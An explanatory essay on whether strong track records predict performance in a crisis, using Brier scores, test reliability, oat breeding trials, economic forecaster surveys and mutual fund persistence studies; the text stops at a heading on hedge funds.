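# Does a strong track record predict who will be right in a crisis?

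## What a track record measures and what a crisis changes

A track record is the scored results of a person, fund or model on past questions or tasks. Investors use track records to choose fund managers, and governments and companies use them to choose forecasters, overseers and AI systems. This makes sense while conditions stay similar to those in the past, but it is less clear that it works when they change abruptly, which is when the choice matters most.

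Suppose a finance ministry has five economic forecasters, each with several years of scored forecasts. A banking panic looks likely within months, and the ministry can act on the advice of only one of them. Whether it should choose the forecaster with the best score depends on what the score measured in ordinary times and how much of that carries over into a panic.

### Scoring a record

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which Brier proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), a paper from the US Weather Bureau. The score is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who was certain and wrong every time would score 1. Here are two invented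 forecasters, Rosa and Karl, on three questions.

| Question | Outcome | Rosa's forecast | Rosa's squared gap | Karl's forecast | Karl's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank raise rates? | Yes (1) | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Will the government fall? | No (0) | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Will the ceasefire hold? | Yes (1) | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.097 | | 0.218 |

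Karl came closer on two of the three questions but has the worse score, because squaring gives one large error a lot of weight. Someone who answered 50 per cent to every question would score 0.25. Some tournaments double these numbers because they follow Brier in adding the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so scores range from 0 to 2. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes tournament scores of this kind, in which a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.5.

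Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. The squared gap has this property, and the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*, the score to expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster controls only the term (*p* − *q*)², and makes it zero by stating *q*. The remaining term belongs to the question. It is 0.25 for an event as uncertain as a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 90 per cent chance, so hard questions worsen everybody's score. Raw Brier scores on different sets of questions are therefore not comparable. A common remedy, as Atanasov and Himmelstein explain, is to subtract the average score of a forecaster's peers on the same question and divide by the spread of the peers' scores. What is left is a standing among peers.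 That is also what the ministry needs, since a panic will probably worsen the raw scores of all five candidates and it has to pick one of them anyway. (In the calculations below the sign is reversed, so that a higher standing is a better one.)

A forecaster can get a good score with modest knowledge. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on the doubled scale, or about 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another and said 30 per cent every time would have scored 0.21 on the same scale from 0 to 1, which is better than the coin-tosser's score. Those forecasts would also have been perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities matched how often it rained. Real forecasters often lack this calibration. In a series of 85 forecasts, Brier found that when forecasters put the chance of rain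 at 80 per cent or more, it rained about half the time.

### Regimes, skill and luck

A regime is a period in which the same causes drive outcomes in roughly the same way. A regime shift is a change from one regime to another, and a crisis is an abrupt and harmful regime shift. Suppose the climate changes so that rain falls on 80 per cent of days. The forecaster who always states 30 per cent now gets a Brier score of 0.41, far worse than coin-tossing. The forecaster is as careful as before, but the earlier record depended on how often it rained in the old regime.

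Even within one regime, a score depends partly on luck. If the ceasefire in Rosa and Karl's example had collapsed, Rosa's score would have been 0.163 and Karl's 0.018, reversing their ranking because of a single event that neither of them influenced. Skill is the part of a score that would recur on a new set of similar questions, and luck is the rest. Luck can easily decide the order after three questions but is much less likely to after a hundred, which is why the tournament organisers in Atanasov and Himmelstein's account waited for more than 100 questions to resolve before they picked the top 2 per cent, the "superforecasters".

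Psychologists have long had the same problem with mental tests, and their solution applies directly to track records. The Personality Project's *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, a textbook chapter, treats every observed score as a true score plus an error that averages out to zero. In a track record, the true score is skill and the error is luck. The chapter gives the example of a class of students who toss a coin before reporting their ages, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. Every answer is wrong, but the average of ten answers from the same student is close to the student's real age.

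Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that is due to skill. It runs from 0, when the ranking is all luck, to 1, when it is all skill, and researchers can estimate it by comparing the same people's results on separate sets of questions. Multiplying a person's distance from the average score by the reliability gives the best guess of how far their skill is from the average. At a reliability of 0.6, a forecaster who scored 2 points above the average probably owes about 1.2 of those points to skill, and the other 0.8 will tend to vanish on the next set of questions. Statisticians call this movement of extreme scores towards the average regression to the mean, and it happens even without a crisis.

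Persistence is the tendency of those who ranked high in one period to rank high in the next. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, note a growing body of research in which forecasters with accurate records tend to stay accurate. But persistence from one calm period to the next is weak evidence about a crisis, because both calm periods may draw on the same skill. The ministry needs to know the calm-crisis correlation, which is the correlation across people or models between skill in ordinary times and skill in a crisis. If it is 1, those who are better in calm periods are better in the crisis by the same proportion. If it is 0, knowing who is skilled in calm periods does not help. If it is below 0, those who are better in calm periods tend to be worse in the crisis, and it would be wiser to avoid them.

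### Why a leader in calm may fail

There are three quite different reasons why the forecaster with the best calm record may do badly in the panic.

The forecaster's lead may have been luck. If so, the crisis did not cause the failure, and the forecaster would have fallen back toward the average in another calm year too. Testing on more questions from calm periods would have revealed this before anyone chose the forecaster.

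A forecaster's lead may also be real, but the crisis may require a different skill. An economist may be excellent at judging how far last quarter's growth will continue into the next quarter but not especially good at predicting when a bank run will spread. Asking more questions in calm periods would not reveal this weakness, because those questions don't test for it.

The forecaster may also be the best of the five in the crisis and still finish near the bottom, because a crisis offers so few questions that the ranking is mostly luck. A panic may produce a dozen questions worth scoring, but their outcomes are correlated, so forecasts about twelve banks in the same panic are closer to one independent test than to twelve. In this case the ministry chose correctly and got a bad result. If it then dismisses the forecaster, it loses a good judge because of very weak evidence.

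### From calm record to crisis result

A single formula joins these reasons. Write the calm record as *x* = *s* + *e*, where *s* is calm skill and *e* is luck, and the crisis result as *y* = *c* + *u*, where *c* is crisis skill and *u* is the luck of the crisis. The covariance of two quantities, which measures how far they move together, can be taken apart piece by piece:

cov(*x*, *y*) = cov(*s*, *c*) + cov(*s*, *u*) + cov(*e*, *c*) + cov(*e*, *u*).

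Now assume that the errors are independent: luck in one period is unrelated to luck in the other, and neither is related to skill. The last three terms are then zero. What remains, cov(*s*, *c*), equals the calm-crisis correlation times the standard deviation of *s* times the standard deviation of *c*. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, here those of *x* and *y*. And since reliability is the variance of skill divided by the variance of the score, the ratio of the standard deviation of *s* to that of *x* is the square root of the calm record's reliability. The same goes for *c* and *y*. Hence

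**correlation of calm record with crisis result = calm-crisis correlation × √(reliability of calm record × reliability of crisis score).**

Charles Spearman published the relation in reverse in 1904. According to the Personality Project chapter, he saw that measurement error weakens any observed correlation, and he divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities to recover the true one.

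The assumption of independent errors can fail. Suppose a fund manager buys gold for a poor reason and holds it through both a calm period and a crisis. If the gold gains in both, the manager has been lucky twice from one purchase, and the two results will agree more closely than the manager's skill warrants. If it gains in the calm period and loses in the crisis, they will agree less closely.

### An example with assumed values

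Take a calm-crisis correlation of 0.5, a calm record with a reliability of 0.6 and a crisis score with a reliability of 0.3. The values are assumptions, though the two reliabilities fit together: by the standard formula for shortening a test, a 100-question record with a reliability of 0.6 would fall to about 0.3 if it had only 30 questions. The correlation between calm record and crisis result is then

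0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.21.

Suppose the ministry has a much longer list and picks from the top 2 per cent. If scores follow a bell curve, this group averages 2.42 standard deviations above the mean, according to the selection table in Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix*, a reference for animal breeders. That lead shrinks with each step from the record in calm times to the result in a crisis.

| Quantity | Calculation | Expected standing (standard deviations above the mean) |
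|---|---|---|
| Calm record | average of the top 2 per cent | 2.42 |
| Calm skill | 2.42 × √0.6 | 1.88 |
| Crisis skill | 1.88 × 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Crisis result | 0.94 × √0.3 | 0.51 |

On the scale in WebAssign's *Percentiles of the Normal distributions*, the forecaster's record in calm periods is at the 99th percentile, and the expected result in a crisis is near the 70th. Choosing forecasters by their record therefore helps, but far less than you would expect from the record. A forecaster chosen this way would beat a randomly chosen rival in the crisis about 64 per cent of the time and finish below average about 30 per cent of the time.

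Luck in the crisis, the last step in the table, makes the benefit of choosing well harder to see because it scatters the results widely. It does not reduce the average benefit, since luck is as likely to help as to hurt. In crisis skill, the selected group averages 0.94 standard deviations above the mean, somewhat above the 80th percentile, and only about one member in six is below average. So a fair number of the disappointing results would come from people the ministry was right to pick.

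In the example, a longer record could raise expected crisis skill from 0.94 to at most 1.21, and only if the ministry could ask endless calm questions and bring the record's reliability to 1. Raising the calm-crisis correlation from 0.5 to 0.8, perhaps by scoring candidates on questions more like those of a panic, would raise expected crisis skill to 1.50 even if the record's reliability stayed the same.

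By the same formula, weak persistence can have more than one explanation. An observed correlation of 0.21 between calm and crisis rankings fits the values above, but it fits equally well if the correlation between calm and crisis skill is 1 and the reliabilities are 0.3 and 0.15. In that case, skill carries over completely and both rankings are simply noisy. We can't tell these cases apart without some estimate of the reliabilities.

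### Oats under stress

Plant and animal breeders have faced the ministry's problem for decades. They must decide whether the varieties that do best in good conditions are also the ones to plant in bad conditions. Falconer (1952), in *The Problem of Environment and Selection*, showed that breeders can relate performance in two environments through a genetic correlation, which is their version of the calm-crisis correlation.

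*Predicting the relative effectiveness of direct versus indirect selection for oat yield* (Atlin and Frey, 1989) estimated this correlation for 116 lines of oats, grown in good conditions and under three kinds of stress that each cut yields by more than half. The correlation between good conditions and soil short of phosphorus was 0.52. For soil short of nitrogen the estimate was 1.08, which in practice means 1, because a true correlation cannot be higher and the estimate has some error. For late planting, which exposed the crop to heat, the correlation was 0.06.

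Heritability, the share of the differences in yield that is genetic, is the counterpart here of a track record's reliability. It was higher in the early-planted oats (0.63) than in any other condition of the experiment, so their yields were a reliable record of performance in calm conditions. Yet Atlin and Frey predicted that, for late-planted oats exposed to heat, choosing lines by those yields would bring only 12 per cent of the gain from choosing lines under heat. Much of the success under heat came from early ripening, which let a plant finish before the worst of it. The figure of 0.06 may be somewhat too low, because the early and late trials took place in different years, and its standard error is 0.24. Even so, it is far from the result for nitrogen.

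These numbers can't be applied to economists or AI systems, but the correlation depended on the kind of stress, and the same may be true for forecasters. There may be no single correlation between their performance in calm periods and in crises, and a candidate who can be trusted in one sort of emergency may be a poor choice in another. Breeders can test plants by withholding fertiliser, but a ministry can't create a banking panic to test forecasters, so it has to estimate the three quantities from past shifts and from tests that imitate a crisis. The following sections do this using evidence from investment funds, economic surveys, forecasting tournaments, epidemic forecasts and machine learning.

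## Separating skill from luck in a record

Two of the three quantities the finance ministry needs are the reliability of the candidates' records in calm periods and the reliability of the crisis score. It can estimate both from scores alone if it has enough of them. A sensible first step is to work out how good a record someone with no skill could get by luck.

### The best of many

Suppose 1,024 people each flip a fair coin ten times, and ten heads counts as a perfect record. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect record, so on average one person will have one, and eleven will have nine heads or more. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one person will have a perfect record, even though the flips involve no skill.

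Forecasters' scores are closer to a bell curve, but the effect is the same. If the ministry's five candidates were equally skilled, the best of them would still typically finish about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. The best of 100 equally skilled forecasters would typically finish about 2.5 standard deviations above it, a lead that would be remarkable among five, and the best of 1,000 would finish about 3.2 above it.

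The field includes everyone who started, even those who did badly and stopped publishing. Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020) point out in *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?* that people who look for a brilliant forecast usually search across many forecasters, economic variables and dates at once. Luck therefore has more chances to produce a winner than the number of forecasters alone suggests.

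### Splitting the spread of scores

The next step is to estimate how much of the spread between forecasters is skill. If skill and luck are independent, the variance of the scores is the variance of skill plus the variance of luck. We can estimate the luck from how much one person's results vary. The economist Cochrane explains this for mutual funds. If returns vary by σ from one period to the next, luck alone makes funds' average returns over *T* periods differ by σ/√*T*. If the averages differ by more than that, some of the difference is skill.

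A forecaster's results, adjusted for the difficulty of each question, might have a standard deviation of 10 points from question to question. Over 100 independent questions, luck then gives the forecaster's average a standard deviation of 10/√100 = 1 point, and so a variance of 1. If the averages of different forecasters have a variance of 2.5, the remaining 1.5 is due to skill. The reliability, which is the share of the variance due to skill, is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, as in the ministry's example.

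Statisticians' term for multiplying each forecaster's lead by the reliability is shrinkage. When records differ in length, each forecaster needs a separate reliability, so shrinkage can change the ranking. Here are two more invented forecasters on the same scale.

| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 25 | 400 |
| Average lead over peers | 5 points | 2 points |
| Variance of luck | 100/25 = 4 | 100/400 = 0.25 |
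| Reliability | 1.5/5.5 = 0.27 | 1.5/1.75 = 0.86 |
| Best estimate of skill | 1.4 points above average | 1.7 points above average |

Tom is the better choice, even though Ines has by far the better score. The ministry could not do this calculation with five candidates alone, because five scores give only a very rough idea of how much skill varies. It would have to take the figure of 1.5 from a larger group of similar forecasters.

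### How many questions a record needs

Let *v* be the variance of skill and *w* the variance of luck on a single question. Averaging over *n* independent questions leaves *v* as it is and divides *w* by *n*, so

**reliability = *v* / (*v* + *w*/*n*) = *n* / (*n* + *w*/*v*).**

A record is half skill and half luck when it covers *w*/*v* questions. The table compares an assumed reliability of 0.12 for a single question with the value of about 0.015 that the ministry's example implies.

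| Independent questions | Reliability if one question has 0.12 | Reliability if one question has 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

A record is about half skill after seven questions with the higher value, but only after 67 with the lower one. With these noisier questions, a record of five is nearly worthless as evidence of skill. The number of questions is therefore of little use in judging a record without an estimate of how noisy a single question is.

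### Questions that share a cause

All of this assumes independent questions. Suppose instead that a forecaster's luck on any two questions has a correlation of ρ, because the outcomes share a cause. The variance of the average luck is then not *w*/*n* but *w*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The record contains as much information as a smaller number of independent questions:

**effective number of questions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).**

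For twenty outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent outcomes is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding questions hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.

Imagine twenty questions about whether particular banks will fail in a panic. An economist who is gloomier than the others will do well on nearly all of them if the panic spreads, and badly on nearly all of them if the central bank stops it. Qu and colleagues make the same point about economic surveys: someone who does well on many variables in one period may have made only one good judgement, about a single factor that moved them all. (Errors that every forecaster shares are harmless here, because they cancel out of a ranking.)

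Skill is hardest to separate from luck in crisis records, because outcomes in a crisis tend to share a cause. In ordinary years, many outcomes have separate causes, and the questions accumulate for as long as the forecaster keeps working. If a single question has a reliability of 0.12, twenty independent questions give a reliability of 0.73, but twenty about the same panic give 0.21, and so would a thousand.

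The ministry's example treated its 30 crisis questions as independent, which gave the crisis score a reliability of 0.3. If the questions had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the reliability would be about 0.03, and the correlation between the calm-period record and the crisis result would drop from 0.21 to 0.07.

Questions about a second crisis improve reliability more than further questions about the first. Twenty questions from each of two unrelated panics count as almost four independent questions, and raise the reliability from 0.21 to 0.34. This works only if both panics require the same skill. The oats that did well without nitrogen but not in the heat are a reason to doubt that they do.

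### Testing for luck by shuffling

Real surveys are messier than these formulas assume. Economists tend to miss in the same direction, some quarters are much harder to forecast than others, and people join and leave. A resampling test deals with this by using the real results to estimate how much forecasters' results would differ by luck alone. *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?* (D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan, 2010) applies such a test to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that began in 1968.

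1. They divided each person's squared error in a quarter by the average squared error of everyone who took part in that quarter. A value of 2 means twice the average. This way nobody looks good merely for having taken part in easy years.
2. They averaged these values over all of a person's forecasts to get a score. Lower is better.
3. They took the errors from each quarter and dealt them out at random among the people who had taken part in it. This created a set of imaginary forecasters who joined and left on the same dates as the real ones but did not differ in skill.
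4. They scored and ranked the imaginary forecasters, and repeated the shuffle 1,000 times.
5. They compared the best real score with the 1,000 best imaginary scores, and did the same at other places in the ranking. A real score outside the range that contains the middle 90 per cent of imaginary ones suggests more than luck.

Suppose one of three economists makes the most accurate forecast two quarters in a row. If we shuffle the errors among the three within each quarter, the same person comes first both times in one shuffle out of three, so the result doesn't show skill. If the economist comes first five quarters in a row, only one shuffle in 81 will match it.

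### Bad forecasters are easier to find than good ones

The survey covered 309 forecasters from late 1968 to 2009, who made an average of about twenty forecasts each. They predicted output and inflation for the current quarter and for a year ahead. On current-quarter output, the forecaster who did better than 95 per cent of the others scored 0.249. Shuffling gave scores between 0.156 and 0.326 for that place in the ranking, so luck could easily explain the result. The best score for current-quarter inflation was 0.000, an apparently perfect record, but shuffling also produced perfect records because some people had made only a few forecasts.

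D'Agostino and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only those who had made at least ten forecasts. The very best narrowly beat the range expected from luck on current-quarter inflation and year-ahead output, but not on the other two measures. The results differed most clearly from luck among the worst forecasters. The worst forecaster of current-quarter output had squared errors averaging 6.7 times the norm, while the worst imaginary forecasters usually scored between 2.0 and 3.4.

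A few terrible forecasters also make everyone else look better, because each score is relative to the average error, which they raise. Once the researchers removed the worst fifth of forecasters, they found little sign that the rest differed in skill. The pattern was similar before and after 1985, around the time the US economy became much steadier, and they found no group of exceptional forecasters in either period.

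Removing the worst fifth, however, makes it harder to detect skill among the remaining forecasters. Some of those removed were probably unlucky rather than unskilled, and without them the real scores are less spread out than luck would make them. Even so, forecasters a quarter of the way down the ranking did slightly better than shuffling would predict. On current-quarter output they scored 0.73, against a range of 0.81 to 0.86 (lower is better). The researchers' description of most participants as "approximately equal" is therefore more accurate than "equal". For the ministry, records like these are more useful for rejecting the worst candidates than for choosing among the others.

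### Looking for skill in 2008

A forecaster might be ordinary overall and still excel at one subject or in one emergency. Qu and colleagues tested for this with Bloomberg's surveys of 14 US economic variables, some going back to 1997 and most running to 2019. They distinguished general skill, averaged over all variables, from specialist skill in related variables such as inflation or housing, and from event skill, averaged over many variables in a short period. Their benchmark was the average forecast of all surveyed firms, which is harder to beat than a typical firm's forecast because individual errors partly cancel.

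When the researchers compared each firm with the average separately, the firm was significantly better in 28 of the 1,273 comparisons and significantly worse in 410. The 28 results don't show that there was a small elite, because luck would have produced about 64 of them at the threshold the researchers used, even if every firm had been exactly as accurate as the average.

The researchers then used a resampling test that accounts for the number of comparisons. Among 121 firms, they found none with general skill, though 36 were significantly worse than the average. They also found no specialist skill in any of five groups of variables. When they tested 1,001 combinations of firm and variable, only a Canadian pension investor's forecasts of US payrolls beat the average. That firm had taken part only during 2005, and it dropped out of the results when the researchers required at least 25 forecasts.

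Qu and colleagues looked for event skill in 17 calendar years. At least one firm beat the average in 2015, 2018 and 2019, and two of these years remained after they corrected for examining 17 years. The years around the 2008 crisis were not among them. This is somewhat surprising, because they cite a theory that skilled investors pay more attention to economy-wide news in recessions, which should make skill easier to see then.

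Some economists may still have been good at forecasting the crisis, because the study used only forecasts from the last seven to ten days before each official figure came out. An economist who foresaw the collapse a year ahead would get no credit for it, and by the last week everyone had much the same information. The event test also needs many variables whose errors are independent once common factors are removed, and 14 is few, especially in a panic. The economists were not incompetent, since most firms were more accurate than a simple statistical model that predicts each figure from its previous value. For 49 firms, the difference was significant even after correcting for multiple comparisons.

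### Mutual funds

Mutual funds provide longer records and far more of them. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) studied 3,156 actively managed US stock funds from January 1984 to September 2006. The researchers measured each fund's alpha, the average return beyond that of a passive portfolio with similar risks. To see what luck alone would produce, they subtracted each fund's alpha from its returns, which made true alpha zero for every fund. They then drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the alphas. They repeated this process to produce 10,000 simulations.

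In each run they drew the same months for every fund, so a month that helped many funds at once also did so in the simulation. This preserves the effect of shared causes, which make the funds' results weaker evidence than the same number of independent results. An earlier study by Kosowski and colleagues had resampled each fund separately and found much more skill. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, later tested the Kosowski method on simulated funds with no skill. At some points in the ranking, it falsely detected skill about 40 per cent of the time, compared with an intended rate of 10 per cent.

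Fama and French compared funds by alpha divided by its standard error, so that short and erratic records would not dominate the top. After expenses, the funds at the 90th percentile scored about 1.0, whereas the 90th percentile would average 1.3 if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. Funds at this level had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3 per cent a year for as long as they were in the sample, and investors would surely have thought their managers brilliant. Fama and French concluded that most of these managers were lucky and that their true alpha after costs was negative. They expected a portfolio of the top 3 per cent of past winners to do about as well in future as cheap index funds.

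Differences in skill were clearer before expenses. The 95th percentile was 2.04, against 1.68 from luck alone, and the 5th percentile was −2.19, against −1.71. Both ends of the real ranking were more extreme than luck alone would produce, so some managers were truly good and others truly bad. A standard deviation in true alpha of about 1.25 per cent a year best reproduced this pattern.

Reliability can be estimated from that figure and the average standard error of a fund's alpha, which was 3.4 per cent a year. For a typical record, it is roughly 1.25²/(1.25² + 3.4²), or 0.12. If a fund beat its benchmark by 4 per cent a year before expenses, skill would account for only about 0.5 points of that, less than the roughly 1.3 points the average fund lost to expenses. The funds had 112 months of returns on average. By the formula for longer records, a fund would need nearly 70 years of returns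 before skill accounted for half its record, and its manager would have to stay equally good throughout.

### When a test finds no skill

A test that fails to detect skill does not prove that there is none. The failure is stronger evidence when the test has more power, meaning a higher chance of detecting skill that exists. Harvey and Liu measured the power of the Fama–French test using real fund returns. They gave some funds a known amount of skill and set the alpha of the others to zero. In a sample of 186 funds from 1984 to 1988, 5 per cent of which were given skill, the test detected that skilled funds existed at most 15 per cent of the time.

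A technical fault caused part of the trouble. When the months are drawn at random, a fund with a short history may get even fewer months than it really had. A handful of months can produce an enormous score by chance, and these scores raise the threshold that real funds must exceed. When Harvey and Liu used only funds with complete histories, the detection rate rose to 22.4 per cent. The rest of the trouble was the same as with the coin-flippers. Among so many unskilled funds, the luckiest had a higher alpha, on average, than the best of the skilled ones. Even when 10 per cent of the funds were skilled, and their skill was greater, the test detected it only about two-thirds of the time.

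So if the test detects no skill, that should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose an investor thinks it equally likely that 5 per cent of the funds are skilled and that none are. If the test has a 15 per cent chance of detecting the skill and detects nothing, the probability that skilled funds exist falls from 50 per cent to between 46 and 49 per cent, depending on the test's false-alarm rate.

Harvey and Liu say their results may change the interpretation of other studies, including the one by D'Agostino and colleagues. The problem with short histories does not affect that study, because each imaginary forecaster joined and left at the same time as a real one. But the study could still have missed a few excellent economists among many ordinary ones who got lucky.

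Fama and French argue that their own test does have power, and they have a good case for their purpose, which is different from detecting nine skilled funds among 186. With 3,156 funds, they could narrow the standard deviation of true alpha to between about 0.75 and 1.75 per cent a year. Researchers can estimate how much skill varies across a large group even when they can't tell which members have it. Over that range, the reliability of a typical fund's record runs from about 0.05 to 0.21, so even at the highest estimate the record is about four-fifths luck. A range is more useful to the ministry than a verdict on whether skill exists, because the ministry can shrink its candidates' scores using the low value and then the high one, and see whether its choice changes.

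An estimate of how much a record reflects skill may become outdated. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) allowed for luck in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* and found that a significant proportion of funds had enough skill to more than cover their costs before 1996, but almost none did by 2006. An estimate based on the earlier years would have overstated the skill behind later records.

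Separating skill from luck also depends on what the record measures. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* reports large differences in skill between managers, lasting as long as ten years. These differences appear mainly in the size of the managers' funds, not in their alpha before expenses. Investors recognise the better managers and give them more money. If it is harder to earn the same percentage return on a larger fund, two managers with equal alphas may differ greatly in skill, and a longer record of alpha would not reveal the difference.

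## Whether winning funds keep winning when markets turn

Even if most fund records are largely luck, past performance may predict later results better in some periods than in others. Investment funds are useful for testing this because databases hold monthly results for thousands of them through several recessions and market falls. The relevant cases for the finance ministry are those in which conditions changed between a fund's earlier record and its later results.

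### Rank, wait and rank again

Researchers usually test persistence by ranking all the funds that exist on a starting date by their results over the previous year or several years, then dividing the ranking into equal groups, often quarters. After a second period, they rank the funds again and count how many moved from each group to each of the others. If the rankings depended only on luck, a fund in the top quarter would have a 25 per cent chance of being there the next year, and about a 6 per cent chance of being there in both of the next two years.

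A test of whether winning funds keep winning has to include funds that closed during the period studied, because leaving them out can create a false pattern. If 100 funds have no skill and a coin toss decides each one's result in each of two periods, about 25 will lose twice. If those 25 close, every surviving fund that lost in the first period will have won in the second, and a researcher who looks only at survivors may conclude that losers recover. Closures are common enough to matter, since about a third of the 1,892 US stock funds in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997) had disappeared by the end of 1993.

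In the classic test, Carhart sorted the funds into ten groups each year from 1963 to 1993 by their return over the previous year. He then followed each group for twelve months, counting any fund that closed up to the date it closed. The best tenth beat the worst by 24 percentage points in the ranking year and by about 8 points in the following year.

Skill probably accounted for less than a third of the lead. Almost half of the gap of 0.67 percentage points a month came from momentum, the tendency of shares that have done well over the past year to keep doing well for a while. The funds in the top group held more of these shares, mostly by chance. After Carhart had also allowed for other differences in the kinds of shares the funds held, 0.28 percentage points remained unexplained, and 0.20 of that lay between the worst group and the next worst. Higher expenses explained about a third of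 this difference. So persistence was clearest among the bad performers, as it was among economic forecasters.

Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Carhart (1997) Mutual Fund Performance Persistence Disappears Out of Sample*, found that mutual fund performance did not persist outside the years Carhart studied.

### A ranking that turned upside down

In recent results, whether winning funds kept winning depended a lot on the dates. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, an annual report by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues at S&P Dow Jones Indices, followed US funds to the end of 2025, including those that closed. The table shows what happened to two groups of large-cap funds, which own shares in large companies.

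| Starting group | In the top quarter the next year | In the top quarter in both of the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from luck alone | 25% | 6% |
| Top quarter in 2023 (173 funds) | 76% | 29% |
| Top quarter in 2021 (164 funds) | 20% | 0% |

None of the 2021 winners stayed in the top quarter through both 2022 and 2023, although about ten would have done so by luck alone. Their results suggest that a fund's record is a poor guide, even though it would look like an excellent one to an investor who saw only the 2023 winners.

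The same contrast appears within a single group of funds. Of the 334 large-cap funds in the top half in 2021, 196 were there again in 2022, 23 were still there in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. About 21 would have remained by luck alone, so the final count looks unremarkable, and Ganti and colleagues take it as evidence that success tends to come from luck. But the individual years don't look like luck. Only 12 per cent of the remaining funds kept their place in 2023, compared with the half expected by luck, and about 74 per cent did in 2024. In a test that spans several years, a strong reversal and strong persistence can offset each other, so that the overall result looks normal.

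The reversal is clearest when we compare the three years to December 2022 with the three years to December 2025. Each row of the next table follows one quarter of the large-cap funds from the first period into the second.

| Quarter in the first period | Top quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Bottom quarter | Merged or closed | Changed style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6% | 17% | 28% | 26% | 7% | 16% |
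| Second | 6% | 28% | 26% | 23% | 8% | 9% |
| Third | 27% | 25% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 11% |
| Bottom | 49% | 15% | 11% | 11% | 8% | 6% |

Only 10 of the 160 funds in the top quarter stayed there, while 79 of the 160 in the bottom quarter moved into it. If results were pure luck, about 22 per cent of each group, or 35 funds, would have reached the top quarter (slightly less than 25 per cent because some funds closed or changed category). Regression to the mean would move both groups toward the average, but it would not put the formerly worst funds ahead of the formerly best.

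### How a shared style can reverse a ranking

A likely cause is investment style. Some managers prefer fast-growing companies, and others prefer established companies with cheap shares. In 2022, when interest rates rose quickly, shares in fast-growing companies fell much further than cheap shares, but rebounded more strongly in 2023. Funds with the same style rise and fall in the ranking together, regardless of their managers' skill.

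A small model shows how this can happen. Let a fund's result, compared with its peers, be

result = *b* × *F* + *a* + luck,

where *b* is how far the fund leans towards a style, *F* is how much that style gained over the others in the period, and *a* is the manager's skill. Assume that *b* and *a* are unrelated and stay the same in both periods, and that luck is independent of everything else. Then, across funds,

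**covariance of the two results = *F*₁ × *F*₂ × variance of *b* + variance of *a*.**

If the style gains in both periods, the first term is positive and makes the ranking look more persistent than skill alone would. If the style gains in one period and loses in the other, the first term is negative and can outweigh the effect of skill.

If *b* and *a* each have a variance of 1 and luck has a variance of 4, the correlation between the two periods is 1/5, or 0.2, with no style effect. If the style gains 3 points in both periods, the correlation rises to 10/14, or 0.71. If it gains 3 points and then loses 3, the correlation is −8/14, or −0.57. Each manager's skill is the same in all three cases. The manager who held gold through a calm period and a crisis presented the same problem, but here it affects hundreds of funds at once.

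By this reasoning, the strong persistence after 2023 is no better evidence of skill than the earlier reversal is of incompetence. However, Ganti and colleagues do not test the explanation. Their tables group stock funds by the size of the companies they own, so they rank funds with opposite styles together. Testing the explanation properly would mean comparing each fund only with others of its style and checking whether the reversal disappeared.

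The other results in the scorecard fit the explanation reasonably well, because the reversal appears for some funds and dates but not others. Between the five years to December 2020 and the five years to December 2025, the top and bottom quarters of large-cap funds did not swap places. In the second period, 14 per cent of the top quarter stayed there and only 6 per cent of the bottom quarter joined them. But among funds that own small companies, 3 per cent of the top quarter stayed there over the same years and 58 per cent fell to the bottom. Small-company funds showed no such collapse over the two three-year periods.

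Some evidence also suggests more ordinary persistence. Among funds that buy high-yield bonds, the debt of riskier companies, 18 of the 38 in the top quarter in the first five-year period were there again in the second. This could be because those funds kept taking a similar level of risk, and 38 is a small number. Poor US stock funds were also more likely to disappear, with 23 per cent of the worst quarter merging or closing within five years, compared with 10 per cent of the best quarter.

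S&P Dow Jones Indices sells the indices that passive funds follow, so it has a commercial interest in showing that active managers disappoint. There is no particular reason to doubt its counts, which use a University of Chicago database. But its commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about how it interprets them, especially its claim that a near-average result over five years means luck.

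### Hedge funds in weak months

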